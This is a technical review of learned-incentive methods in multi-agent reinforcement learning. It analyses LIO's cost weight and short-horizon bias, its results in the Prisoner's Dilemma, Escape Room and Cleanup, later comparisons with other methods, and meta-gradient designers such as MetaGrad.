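c < p(1 − p)² × 2β/(1 − γ)

The factor p(1 − p)² has a maximum of 4/27, about 0.148, at p = 1/3. So with the same numbers, if c is above 0.03, the payment falls at every level of cooperation until it reaches zero. There is no cycle, because the benefit of paying falls to zero as cooperation does.

### One update against the whole payment

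In the lever example, any c above 0.125 makes the first gradient negative, because paying 1 more costs 0.5c immediately and brings in only 0.0625 in the next episode. A LIO agent with c = 1 would therefore learn to pay nothing, even though at that cost a payment of 2 would leave it 8 better off every time the recipient pulled the lever.

The incentivizer gains 0.0625 in one episode from one recipient update, but the recipient keeps its new parameters after that episode. If the higher probability of pulling lasted, the incentivizer would recover its 0.5 after eight episodes and profit from then on. LIO's objective includes the whole payment but only the first episode's gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at θ = 0.5, a lasting benefit of 2 per episode would exceed the charge of 5 by the third episode. An incentivizer that counted five later episodes would find a higher payment worthwhile at any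 θ below 1.

The comparison also depends on the recipient's learning rate β. Halving β halves the benefit in the next episode but leaves the charge unchanged, so it halves the largest cost weight c at which the incentivizer will still pay. The right setting of c therefore depends on the recipient's learning rate, even though that rate has nothing to do with what a payment is worth to the giver.

Similar trouble occurs elsewhere when a program judges a learning process by its first few steps. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied methods that automatically tune a neural network's learning rate. Such methods usually measure the network's error after a limited number of updates, because running more updates takes too much computation. Wu and colleagues found that these methods set learning rates too small by several orders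 of magnitude, even when they measured the error after 100 updates. A small learning rate quickly reduces the error caused by random fluctuation, but it sacrifices slower progress that would help later.

The bias in their simplified model disappears if there is no noise, or if the error surface curves equally in all directions. LIO's bias against paying appears even with exact gradients, which have no noise, and a single parameter, which rules out uneven curvature, because the agent is charged immediately but gets most of the benefit later.

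### Choosing the cost weight in practice

Yang and colleagues report that c is a sensitive parameter. If it is too large, the cost term drives the payments to zero at the start of training, before either agent has learned their effect. If it is zero, an agent may give rewards that serve no purpose. They found that 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well, which makes the cost of giving almost zero.

Their explanation, that the agents need time to learn the effect of payments, is surely partly right. At the start of training, the incentivizer can calculate the cost exactly from its own network, but it has to estimate the benefit from a few noisy episodes. More data would fix that estimate, but it would not help an incentivizer whose exact one-step benefit is smaller than the charge.

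A rough calculation suggests that the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments were also close to running into this second problem. They used a policy learning rate of 0.001 and five plays per episode. If the recipient had one policy parameter and cooperated half the time, the largest workable c would be about 0.00125. The limit for a neural network would probably be higher, because its many parameters move together, but the estimate is still much nearer to the values that worked than to 1.

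The values of c they list for each game vary more than "0.001 and 0.0001" suggests. They set c to 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to 0.0001 in Cleanup, a larger game in which somebody has to clear a river before apples will grow. In Escape Room they set it to 1, apparently the full price, but gave the cost term its own copy of Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. Doubling c then barely changes Adam's steps. How much the cost matters depends instead on the learning rates, and they set the rate for the cost to 0.0001, a tenth of the rate for the benefit. LIO's success in Escape Room with c = 1 is therefore not evidence that it can learn to pay when its objective weighs payments at full price.

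Baumann and colleagues likewise gave their planning agent a tiny cost weight of 0.0002. But because the planner could switch to punishing defection, the extra rewards and punishments it had to hand out shrank towards zero. A LIO agent can only reward, so the more cooperation it brings about, the more reward it has to hand out.

One of the reviewers of Yang and colleagues' paper asked for a systematic study of how different values of c affect the payments and the total return. The reviewer suspected that in Escape Room the cost sorts the agents into those that pull the lever and those that leave, and that with a lower cost the roles would blur and the total would fall. The published paper does not include such a study. It leaves open how an agent could account for the cost adaptively, so that the cost does not eliminate the payments before their effect is measurable. A weight on the cost that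 started near zero and rose during training would address the noisy early episodes. To address the short horizon as well, the weight would have to depend on the recipient's learning rate, or the incentivizer would have to count the benefits of more than one episode.

### Two LIO agents, and one LIO agent with a plain learner

In the experiments, payments cost the payer nothing. The agents learned from sampled episodes and could see both agents' actions in the previous play. This makes the game richer than the one in the proof, because the agents could in principle learn tit-for-tat. They trained for 60,000 episodes of five plays each. At first they chose every action at random, and the share of random actions fell to 1% over the first 5,000 episodes.

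Over 20 runs, pairs of LIO agents came close to a joint reward of −2 per play, the result of mutual cooperation, while two naive learners end up near −4. LIO's result matches what Foerster and colleagues reported for LOLA with sampled gradients, and is close to LOLA's result with exact gradients. It supports the proposition under noisier conditions, but payments were still free to the giver, so it doesn't show whether the agents would cooperate if payments cost something.

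If two cooperating LIO agents give each other the same amount, the payments cancel and each is left with −1, even when the full payment is deducted from the giver's reward. Yang and colleagues also paired a LIO agent with an ordinary policy gradient learner, which cannot pay. The LIO agent defected while paying the other to cooperate, and the joint reward settled near −3.

The formulas from the proof predict this. The plain learner gives nothing, so the gap the LIO agent faces is 0. With the numbers used earlier, the LIO agent's probability of cooperating falls by 0.1 per training round, while the gap it offers the plain learner grows past 1. The LIO agent would defect even if it paid full price, because what it owes depends only on the other agent's move, and defecting always earns it 1 more.

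The paid agent gets −3 from the game plus η_C, compared with −2 under mutual defection, so it is better off whenever η_C is above 1.

| Payment η_C | Paid agent | LIO agent, free payments | LIO agent, full price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

If the full payment is deducted from the payer's reward, both agents do better than under mutual defection only when the payment is between 1 and 2, and they can never both do as well as under mutual cooperation. If payments are free, the LIO agent has no reason to keep them small, and an agent that receives more than 2 does better than it would under mutual cooperation.

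Payments for defection cannot be negative, so the payment for cooperation, η_C, must exceed 1 to make cooperating strictly worthwhile, and any payment that does so leaves the paid agent better off than mutual defection would. But the paid agent may keep cooperating after the payment drops below that level, as the agent at the lever did in the asymmetric Escape Room. Yang and colleagues do not report how much the LIO agent paid in the Prisoner's Dilemma pairing, so we cannot tell from the joint reward of −3 whether the plain learner gained or lost.

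Economists have found the same pattern among players who reason perfectly and pay in full. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) let players make binding promises of payment before a game begins. In one example, each of two people can contribute to a public good. Both get 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that person gets −1 and the other gets 4. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, mutual contribution becomes an equilibrium.

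However, those promises are not an equilibrium, because one player can do better by promising slightly more than 1 for each contribution that either player makes. The other player then contributes, while the first does not and ends up with almost 3 instead of 2. Jackson and Wilkie conclude that when players also choose their promises, every equilibrium of this example is inefficient.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Yang and colleagues used, a player can defect and pay the other slightly more than 1 to cooperate. If the full payment is deducted from the payer's reward, the payer ends up with slightly less than the −1 it would get from mutual cooperation. With free payments, it keeps 0.

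## What did the experiments find, and have they held up?

Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, Yang and colleagues tested LIO on Escape Room and Cleanup, and reported near-optimal results in both. Three other groups have since compared LIO with their own methods, and their results are much less favourable to LIO.

### Escape Room

The asymmetric Escape Room fixes the agents' roles, but in the symmetric version any agent can take either role and reward the others, so the agents have to work out who does what as they learn. Yang and colleagues ran each method 20 times, with two agents (one must pull the lever) and with three (two must pull it).

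LIO agents reached or came close to the best possible total rewards of 9 for two agents, 8 for three and 17 for five. A version of LIO that estimated the other agents' policies also solved the two- and three-agent games, but learned more slowly. Policy gradient agents that could not reward each other never found a cooperative solution. They either stayed at the start or headed straight for the closed door, and their total reward was negative.

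LIO beats agents that cannot give rewards, as expected. It is more informative to compare it with agents that can give rewards but learn to do so by ordinary reinforcement learning. The authors built two kinds. One chose at every step whether to give each of the other agents a fixed reward, which the authors set to 2 after also trying 1.5 and 1.1. The other chose any amount between 0 and 2, with some randomness so that it would try different amounts. Both kinds lost as much reward as they gave. The authors also added the same reward-giving actions to LOLA agents.

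All of these agents solved the game in some runs and failed in others. For the symmetric game, the paper shows this only as wide bands around the learning curves. In the asymmetric game, a LOLA agent paired with a plain learner found the cooperative solution in two of 20 runs, and policy gradient agents with a give-reward action never found it.

Yang and colleagues call the erratic results strong evidence for their timing argument against conventional reinforcement learning. Poor tuning is not an obvious alternative explanation, because they searched over exploration and learning rates separately for each method, adjusting one setting at a time. The resulting settings were quite different. In the three-agent game, LIO agents kept taking random actions 30% of the time until the end of training, while the policy gradient agents did so 5% or 10% of the time.

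The methods penalized giving differently. Give-reward agents had the full amount they gave deducted from their own reward, while LIO's cost term had a tenth of the learning rate used for the benefit. Without the deduction, give-reward agents would have had no reason to stop giving, but they would still have had no reason to reward pulling the lever in particular, because the benefit would still have arrived an episode too late. The timing argument therefore probably holds despite this difference, but some of LIO's advantage may come from its weaker penalty.

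### Whom the agents paid

A high total does not show that the incentives went to the right agents. To check this, Yang and colleagues sorted the trained LIO agents into "Cooperators", whose final policy favoured the lever, and "Winners", whose final policy favoured the door. They then averaged the incentives each type had received during training for each of the three possible moves.

Cooperators had received payments for going to the lever and almost nothing for other moves. By the end of training, Winners received almost nothing for any move, while Cooperators were still receiving payments. The authors attribute this to Cooperators learning to avoid the cost of paying when it brought them no benefit.

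An agent that nearly always stands at the lever loses 1 for getting there, whatever the other agent does next. The other agent's policy hardly affects the lever agent's return, so the benefit term of the lever agent's LIO objective is close to zero and the cost term pushes its payments down. The agent at the door earns 10 only if somebody pulls the lever, so it still has a reason to pay.

In a two-agent run that the authors plot in detail, the Winner gave no incentive in some episodes. They suggest that an incentive may be unnecessary when the recipient's policy already leans strongly enough towards the lever. In a three-agent run, agent 3 ended up at the door and rewarded both of the others for pulling the lever.

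The better evidence that payments created the roles is that agents without payments never divided the work. Sorting agents by their final roles cannot show this, because an agent that happened to pull the lever more often would also have collected more payments for it.

### Cleanup

Escape Room has three positions and lasts at most five steps. Cleanup is closer to the games researchers use to study social dilemmas in deep reinforcement learning. Agents move around a grid with a river on one side and an area where apples grow on the other, and each agent earns a reward of 1 for every apple it collects. As waste accumulates in the river, apples grow more slowly, and at a certain threshold they stop growing. Each episode begins with the waste above that threshold and no apples on the map, so someone has to clean the river, which earns nothing, before any agent can earn a reward.

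Yang and colleagues trained two agents on a 7×7 map and on a 10×10 map, with 50 steps per episode. The larger map is harder because the setting for apple regrowth is 0.3 instead of 0.5, and apples stop growing at a waste level of 0.4 instead of 0.6. Each agent sees the whole map as an image and cleans by firing a beam that is five cells long and three wide. Yang and colleagues removed the original game's second beam, which takes another agent out of play for a while. They also removed the ability to turn around, so their agents always face up the map.

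LIO's incentive function also had some help, because its input included a list of which agents had just fired the cleaning beam. One comparison method, an agent that could choose how much reward to give, received the same list.

All the agents in Cleanup learned by an actor-critic method. This is a form of policy gradient in which a second network, the critic, estimates how much return to expect, and the agent reinforces actions that turn out better than the estimate. The authors compared LIO with four alternatives:

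- plain actor-critic agents, which cannot pay
- actor-critic agents with the two kinds of give-reward action
- inequity-averse agents, which in this experiment lost some reward when they earned more than the other agent
- centrally trained agents, which maximise the joint reward and so give a rough upper limit

Each method had five runs, compared with 20 in the smaller games, and the returns were published only as curves. On both maps, LIO agents collected significantly more apples than the plain actor-critic, give-reward and inequity-averse agents, and came close to the centrally trained ones. One LIO agent specialised in cleaning the river, while the other collected almost all the apples and gave the cleaner incentive rewards. Their rewards from the game itself were therefore very unequal. The plain actor-critic agents also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples, which was worse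 for the pair.

Around episode 30,000 of training on the smaller map, an agent that had been cleaning consistently stopped for a time. According to the authors, this happened because agents never stop exploring, so an agent sometimes receives a payment for the wrong action and changes its behaviour.

The amount an agent lost by giving differed between the methods even more here than in Escape Room. With LIO's cost weight of 0.0001, an agent that gave the maximum of 2 at each of the 50 steps would lose 0.01 in total, or a hundredth of an apple. If the actor-critic agents lost the full amount of each gift, as the policy gradient agents did in Escape Room, the same gifts would have lost them 100 apples. Rewarding others for cleaning would not be worthwhile at anything like that rate, so the give-reward agents had good reason to give little even if they could have learned what their gifts achieved.

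### Paying for a missed shot

An incentive function could succeed in Cleanup by rewarding something that often accompanies cleaning, such as standing in the river. To test for this, Yang and colleagues periodically paused training and paired the LIO agent that became the harvester with three scripted partners. One moved around in the river without cleaning, another fired the cleaning beam and cleared waste, and the third fired the beam but missed.

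The incentive function's input already included whether the partner had fired, so distinguishing successful cleaning from missing was the harder test. The harvester had to recognise from the image whether there was waste in the beam's path. On the 7×7 map, it did so for much of training. At episodes 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000, it gave significantly more reward for successful cleaning than for missing, averaged over 20 test episodes each time.

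But after 40,000 episodes, the harvester also rewarded the partner that missed. The authors suggest the harvester may have forgotten the difference because by then its real partner nearly always cleaned successfully.

This fits how LIO learns, because both terms of its objective are computed from episodes the agents played. If the partner hardly ever misses, rewarding misses adds almost no benefit and almost no cost, so neither term corrects it. The reward the network gives for a missed shot then depends mostly on what it has learned to give in similar-looking situations, and a successful shot looks very similar. A higher cost weight would not directly solve this, because the cost term counts only rewards given during training.

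Yang and colleagues propose keeping the rate of random actions high enough that partners continue to make mistakes, and point to Escape Room, where the payments stayed correct. The settings are consistent with this, since random actions fell to 5% in Cleanup but only to 10% in two-agent Escape Room and 30% in the three-agent version. However, the games differ in many other ways, and Yang and colleagues did not test the explanation by varying the rate within Cleanup. The mistaken payments do no harm while the partner keeps cleaning properly, but a new partner could collect them by firing at clean water.

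### Does this version of Cleanup need payments?

The comparison with actor-critic agents matters most for LIO's result in Cleanup, because it is supposed to show what self-interested agents achieve without incentives. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) got the opposite result in *D3C*. They trained ordinary actor-critic agents on the small Cleanup game from the LIO paper, and these agents did well without sharing rewards. They ran this experiment while testing their own method, in which each agent learns what share of its reward to pass to the others and the group's total reward stays the same.

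Gemp and colleagues did not run LIO because each LIO agent needs access to the others' policies, and their software kept the agents separate. They instead suggested comparing the final level of their curves with the published LIO curve for the 10×10 map. Both LIO and D3C appear to approach the maximum, so Gemp and colleagues concluded that this version of Cleanup does not distinguish between the two methods.

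Comparing curves across papers is a weak way to rank methods, since small differences in the game or in how each group measures returns can shift the curves. The result for ordinary actor-critic agents is more damaging because it doesn't depend on LIO's final score. If agents that pursue only their own reward can score close to the maximum, a high score is no longer evidence that incentives solved a social dilemma.

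The two groups trained their actor-critic agents differently, which may explain why only one group's did well. Yang and colleagues updated theirs from one step of experience at a time, while Gemp and colleagues used stretches of up to 100 steps, longer than a 50-step episode in the original experiment. In Cleanup, an agent has to walk back from the river before it can eat the apples its cleaning produced, so longer stretches should make it easier to learn that cleaning leads to apples.

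They also differed in the entropy bonus, a term that encourages a policy to stay random. The LIO paper fixed its weight at 0.1 for every method, while the D3C paper used 0.003. Gemp and colleagues used their software's default settings without tuning them. Neither paper tests which of these differences matters. If any of them does, LIO's advantage over plain actor-critic agents in Cleanup partly reflects how those agents learned.

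Yang and colleagues argued that their version was harder than the original game. In the original, an agent can stand among the apples, turn towards the river and clean from there. Their agents cannot turn, so a cleaner has to walk to the river and leave the apples to the other agent, which does make cleaning a bigger sacrifice. Gemp and colleagues, however, describe this version as very restricted and mention its high rate of apple regrowth.

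Both descriptions can be accurate, because the temptation to leave the cleaning to others also depends on the number of agents. If two agents share the apples equally, the one that cleans still gets half of what its work produces. In the original game, with five agents, it would get a fifth. On a small map, the walk back to the apples is also short. Yang and colleagues' own actor-critic agents did learn to clean, which suggests that cleaning was worthwhile for an agent even without a payment, but they kept competing for apples afterwards.

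The five-agent game leaves more room for improvement. Over ten runs of it, Gemp and colleagues found that sharing rewards raised both the group's total and individual rewards above what ordinary actor-critic agents achieved. Neither they nor Yang and colleagues ran LIO on this game. Yang and colleagues compared LIO only indirectly with agents that earn extra reward for influencing what others do. In earlier work on the five-agent game, inequity-averse agents had scored about 250 after 160 million steps, and influence-seeking agents 200 after 300 million. Since LIO beat inequity-averse agents on the small maps, Yang and colleagues inferred that it would compare favourably with influence-seeking agents too. That inference depends on the ranking carrying over from two agents to five, and from a game in which an agent may recover the reward it gives up by cleaning to one in which it is less likely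 to.

### Other games and larger groups

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared LIO with inequity-averse and influence-seeking agents. Their own method, LASE, has each agent give away part of its reward. An agent gives more to those whose latest actions helped it more than it expected. They tested all the methods on four grid games, with five runs each.

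One was a version of Cleanup for four agents on an 8×8 map, in which an agent has to stand on the waste to remove it. The others were:

- **Coin Game.** Two agents collect coins in two colours, one for each agent. Any coin earns its collector 1, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2.
- **Stag Hunt.** Four agents can each catch a hare alone for 1, or hunt a stag worth 10 with at least one partner and share the reward. An agent leaves the game after one successful hunt.
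- **Snowdrift.** Four agents share a map with six piles of snow. Removing a pile earns every agent 6, including the one that removes it, but costs that agent 4.

Kong and colleagues report that LIO struggled in all four but show those results only as curves. They give numbers for larger versions of Cleanup and Snowdrift, with eight agents on a 12×12 map. The table shows the group's total reward.

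| Method | Cleanup, 8 agents | Snowdrift, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|
| LASE | 56.5 | 232.6 |
| Inequity aversion | 20.8 | 227.8 |
| Influence-seeking | 3.5 | 207.5 |
| Plain actor-critic | 0.1 | 135.0 |
| LIO | 1.3 | 20.3 |

In this version of Cleanup, plain actor-critic agents earned almost nothing, so it has the dilemma that the two-agent version may lack. LIO did slightly better, but its total of 1.3 means the eight agents together collected about one apple per episode. The influence-seeking agents beat LIO in both games, contrary to what Yang and colleagues had inferred.

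The Snowdrift result is stranger. An agent that removes a pile gains 6 and loses 4, so it comes out 2 ahead even if no other agent rewards it. It would gain more if another agent removed the pile, but removing it is still better than leaving it there. If the payoffs were the same as in the four-agent version, each removal was worth 8 × 6 − 4 = 44 to the group, which implies that plain actor-critic agents removed about three of the 12 piles per episode and LIO agents removed about one every two episodes. LIO agents therefore failed both to find useful incentives and to learn to remove piles, which would have benefited them even without incentives.

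One possible cause is that the payments were large enough to obscure the rewards from the game. An untrained incentive function of the design Yang and colleagues describe pays around the middle of its range, which is 1 if the cap is 2. With eight agents, each would initially receive about 7 per step from the other seven. If those payments were slightly higher for waiting than for clearing snow, the difference could easily outweigh a gain of 2. Training should eventually correct this, but an incentivizer in a group of eight also has a noisier estimate of how much each recipient's learning benefits it.

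It is hard to know whether this is what happened, because Kong and colleagues do not list their LIO settings and did not release their code with the paper. They do say that LIO is difficult to apply to different environments because someone has to choose the scale of its payments by hand. Their agents also observed only part of the map, while the LIO agents in the original Cleanup observed all of it and which agents had fired the beam. An incentive function has little basis for paying a distant agent if its input doesn't include what that agent is doing.

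The LASE results are good evidence that LIO does not transfer easily to new games and larger groups, but weaker evidence about how well it could do there with careful tuning. When a method performs far below plain actor-critic agents in a game where cooperating already benefits the agent that does it, poor settings are at least as likely an explanation as a flaw in the idea. The same caution applies to the original paper's comparisons, since researchers usually know their own method better than the ones they compare it with.

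### When the payoffs change

Altmann and colleagues give more detail about their LIO setup and are the only one of these three groups to run it on a game from the original paper. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs, but 150 plays per episode instead of five. They trained each method for 4,000 epochs of ten episodes and repeated this 20 times. LIO reached a high level of cooperation.

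This supports the original result and extends it slightly. Yang and colleagues set the cost weight to 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while Altmann and colleagues set it to 0.001. LIO agents can therefore learn to cooperate in this game when they are penalized for giving incentives, although the penalty tested was close to zero, at a thousandth of its full size.

The study's main purpose was to see what happens when the rewards change size during training, for example because a sensor wears out or demand rises. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the gap between the payments for cooperating and defecting has to grow or shrink by the same factor.

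The authors tried four schedules. The last column of this table scales the original threshold of 1 accordingly.

| Schedule | Size of rewards compared with the original | Gap needed in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Linear increase | rises from 1 to 5 times | rises from 1 to 5 |
| Stepwise increase | 10 times at first, 13 times in the last quarter | rises from 10 to 13 |
| Exponential decay | falls from 1 to about 0.02 times | falls from 1 to about 0.02 |
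| Damped cosine | swings between 0 and 1 times, with shrinking peaks | never above 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LIO's cooperation fell significantly when the rewards changed. For the two increasing schedules, this follows from the cap on incentives, which Altmann and colleagues set to 3. Under the linear schedule, the incentive gap needed to make cooperation worthwhile passes 3 at epoch 2,000, halfway through training. Under the stepwise schedule, the gap needed is at least 10 from the start, so LIO could not have learned an incentive function that made cooperation worthwhile.

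The cap cannot explain the trouble with shrinking rewards, since a payment of 3 is then more than enough. The cost of giving may play a part, because by the end of the exponential decay the other player's cooperation is worth about one fiftieth of what it was at the start, but a payment of 1 costs the giver as much as before. Unless the incentivizer's returns are rescaled as well, this has the same effect as raising the cost weight about fiftyfold. LIO was especially sensitive to the damped cosine, under which the rewards come close to zero around epochs 785, 2,356 and 3,927. At those points the game's outcomes barely differ, so an incentivizer has almost nothing to learn from.

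DRIVE, the method Altmann and colleagues propose, avoids the problem by tying the incentives to the rewards themselves. Agents report their rewards to each other and exchange the differences. If one player exploits the other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the exchange in effect swaps their payoffs, whatever the scale of the rewards. The method requires agents to report their rewards honestly. In the experiments, agents using DRIVE kept cooperating under all four schedules, apart from brief dips when the damped cosine brought the rewards close to zero.

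They also tested the methods on the Coin Game with two and with four agents, and on Harvest, in which 12 agents collect apples that grow back more slowly when fewer are left nearby. Even when the rewards didn't change, LIO was less cooperative in these games than both DRIVE and a method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. In the two-agent Coin Game, it also did worse than the published results of POLA-DiCE, a successor to LOLA. When the rewards changed, LIO got worse in the two-agent Coin Game and in Harvest but held steady in the four-agent Coin Game. The paper doesn't explain this exception.

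Altmann and colleagues treated LIO reasonably but not generously. They used the same learning settings for every method in every experiment. They chose these settings through a coarse search in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the two-agent Coin Game with unchanged rewards. Yang and colleagues had tuned each method separately for each game. They had also used a minimum rate of random actions, which Altmann and colleagues do not list among their settings.

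The cap in Harvest also looks too low. Yang and colleagues chose caps that could outweigh anything an agent might lose by cooperating, including rewards it passes up. Altmann and colleagues describe their caps as the largest penalty in each game, and they used 0.25 for Harvest. But an agent that cooperates in Harvest mainly loses the apples it leaves on the tree, each worth 1. At least four other agents would have to give the maximum incentive at the same time to make up fully for one apple, and each would share the benefit with everyone else nearby.

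## What do the meta-gradient extensions add?

LIO assumes that at least some agents in a game have their own incentive function, but in many settings nobody would have a reason to install one. MetaGrad, which Yang, Wang and colleagues published in 2022, needs only one incentive function and gives it to a central designer that does not play the game. The agents are ordinary learners that cannot reward each other. The designer tries to maximise some measure of how well the whole group is doing, such as the sum of everyone's extrinsic rewards minus the incentives it gives out.

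Baumann and colleagues' planning agent also acts from outside the game, but it anticipates the players' next learning step. MetaGrad's designer instead waits until the players have updated, then measures the result in a new episode, as LIO does. MetaGrad also works in games that last many steps.

### Looking M updates ahead

The designer holds η fixed while the agents make M policy updates:

θ_M(η) = θ₀ + Δθ₀(η) + Δθ₁(η) + … + Δθ_{M−1}(η)

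Every Δθ depends on η because the agents learn from rewards that include the incentives. The agents then play the validation trajectory with θ_M, where M is the look-ahead length. The designer differentiates its return on that trajectory with respect to η, using LIO's chain rule with one term for each agent. When M = 1, the calculation is the same as LIO's except for the objective.

The method only requires each agent's reward to be a differentiable function of the incentive, so the designer can set tax rates as well as add to the extrinsic reward. Yang, Wang and colleagues also derived, but did not test, a version for agents that use Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting a policy directly.

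MetaGrad needs half as many episodes as LIO, because the agents start each round with the policies that produced the last validation trajectory and can learn from that trajectory again.

The designer's update borrows from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method. PPO discourages large policy changes by clipping its objective, so that an update gains nothing from pushing the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one further outside a narrow range around 1. Yang, Wang and colleagues show that the argument for PPO still holds when a single agent's policy is replaced with the agents' joint policy, which depends on η through their updates. But their algorithm takes only one step in η per validation trajectory. The new and old policies are identical at the start of that step, so the ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping would matter only if the designer took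 several steps on the same data.

### What a longer look-ahead could buy

After one update, each agent has responded only to its own incentives. Suppose the designer rewards agent 2 for pulling the lever in Escape Room. The first update makes agent 2 pull it more often, but agent 1 cannot learn from finding the door open more often until the second update. With M = 1, the designer's gradient therefore omits the reward's effect on what agent 1 learns. The gradient would capture this effect only if the agents played a new episode between updates and it included how η changed those episodes. In MetaGrad's formula, the agents collect all M learning episodes with their starting policies, which would leave the effect out.

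A longer look-ahead could also reduce LIO's bias against paying, but only if the objective changed too. In the lever example, one more unit of payment raises the next episode's return by 0.0625 and costs 0.5 at full price. If the giver kept paying for eight updates, the return in the last episode would rise by about 0.5, which would cover only one of the eight payments. The gains could exceed the total cost only if the objective also counted the return from every episode along the way. They would then be about 0.0625, 0.125, 0.1875 and so on, and their sum would overtake the total cost after about 15 updates. MetaGrad counts only the return on the validation trajectory, so raising M would not be enough.

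*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) does count every episode. Its designer keeps its policy fixed while simulated participants make 50 learning updates, adds up its returns over all of them, and differentiates through the whole sequence. The participants then start again from random policies. The researchers tested this method in 12 two-player games, in which the designer influences the other player through its own moves. It matched the best alternative in 11 games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it clearly beat all the alternatives, including tit-for-tat and a designer trained with LOLA.

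In another of their games, four participants contribute to a common fund and the designer decides how to share it out. A designer trained with a look-ahead of ten updates led to higher total earnings than four standard sharing rules. It also did better in an experiment with 236 groups of human participants, although people dropped out so often that Balaguer and colleagues had to discard 39% of the responses. These results make a good case for a long look-ahead when the designer can be trained on simulated learners. They do not show how much the length itself helps, because the LOLA comparison also differed in other ways, such as counting only the return after the predicted step.

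Looking ahead can also change which equilibrium the agents reach. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, studied a method that differentiates through several updates of every player. In Stag Hunt, ordinary policy gradient led to cooperation from 27.0% of the starting points on a grid, and their method from 42.6%. The improvement came from the term that accounts for the other players' learning. But they compared looking ahead with not looking ahead, so it is still unclear how many updates are worth including.

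### What it costs

The program has to store the intermediate results of each update until the backward pass uses them, so memory use grows with M. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) notes that with large models, a single update typically fills the available memory. The usual remedy is to store some results and recompute the rest, which takes more time. The program can also stop the backward pass early, but according to *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (2026), the result is accurate only if the pass covers nearly all the updates.

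Noise is a more serious problem for agents that learn from sampled episodes. Bonnet, Caron and colleagues measured this noise in *One Step at a Time* (2021), using a single agent that played the video game Snake while adjusting its discount factor and three other learning settings by meta-gradient.

| Look-ahead length | Final return | Noise in the meta-gradient (one update = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Settings fixed | 67 | – |
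| 1 | 85 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 23.5 |

Each return is an average of only three runs, and the runs with one update differed widely. A second experiment supports the view that noise caused the decline after three updates. In a simpler prediction task, Bonnet and colleagues averaged 256 estimates of the meta-gradient at every step, which removed most of the noise, and the longer look-aheads then did better than a single update. In Snake, they also tried a weighted average of the gradients for one, two and three updates, with the most weight on the gradient for one update. It reached a return of 115 with a noise level of 1.7, so this kind of average may be the way to look further ahead with the least computation.

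Accounting for updates after the first also introduces Hessians into the gradient. Liu and colleagues show that errors in estimating these Hessians can bias the gradient considerably.

Incentives also become outdated if the designer changes η only once every M updates, because the agents keep learning from incentives that it might already have corrected. Bonnet and colleagues avoided this by running all the updates, adjusting the settings, and then keeping only the first update. A designer could do the same with simulated agents, but it could not undo real agents' learning.

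None of MetaGrad's experiments test these trade-offs, because they all used M = 1. Yang, Wang and colleagues write that a designer should ideally wait until the agents have finished learning before changing the incentive function, but that this would take far too many episodes. In an appendix they are less sure that waiting would help. The designer will replace each intermediate incentive function anyway, so the agents' best response to it may not show the best direction for the next change. Both positions are reasonable, and an experiment with M = 3 or M = 5 would have helped decide between them.

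Differentiating through only one update is still common. In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xia and Herrmann (2026) used meta-gradients to teach each member of a team how to weigh the team's several goals. They too measured the effect on a fresh trajectory and ignored earlier updates, because tracking them takes a lot of computation.

### MetaGrad in Escape Room and Cleanup

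In Escape Room, the incentive function has one output for each of the three possible moves instead of one for each agent. All agents that make the same move receive the same amount, between 0 and 2, so the network does not need more outputs for a larger group. This let Yang, Wang and colleagues test ten agents, compared with at most five in the LIO paper.

If n agents play and m of them have to pull the lever, the designer's best possible score is

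10(n − m) − m − m(1 + ε)

The n − m agents that leave earn 10 each, the m agents at the lever lose 1 each, and the designer pays each of those m agents 1 plus a small ε to make pulling worthwhile. The resulting score is about 26 for ER(5,2) (30 − 2 − 2) and about 40 for ER(10,5) (50 − 5 − 5). MetaGrad came close to both scores, which deduct payments in full, so the designer must have learned to pay little more than necessary. In a two-agent game, the agent at the lever received slightly more than 1 during most of training, and payments to the agent at the door fell to zero.

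The main comparison was with a designer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with its incentives treated as actions, at the same time as the agents learned. Yang, Wang and colleagues tried a version that could give incentives of any size between 0 and 2 and versions limited to a few fixed sizes, such as 0 and 1.1. They report that neither kind solved the game. Only one of eight runs succeeded, and it used the same random seed as the search that chose the method's settings, so it probably succeeded because those settings happened to suit that seed.

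They attribute the failures to the same delay that causes agents with a give-reward action to fail in the LIO experiments. The designer can learn that an incentive is useful only if it happens to repeat that incentive in the episode where the earlier one takes effect.

The tuning was fairer than in many such comparisons because every method got the same search, which started from 128 random combinations of settings and repeatedly dropped the worse half. The treatment of payment costs was less equal. During training, the ordinary designer lost the full amount it paid, while MetaGrad trained on the cost separately, with a learning rate about 13 times lower than the one for the benefit. As with LIO, this kept the cost from shutting down payments early on. The final scores deduct payments in full, however, so MetaGrad can't have won by overspending.

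They also adapted Baumann and colleagues' planner to the two-agent Escape Room. The planner learned more slowly than MetaGrad and became unstable, so they stopped its runs after 6,000 episodes.

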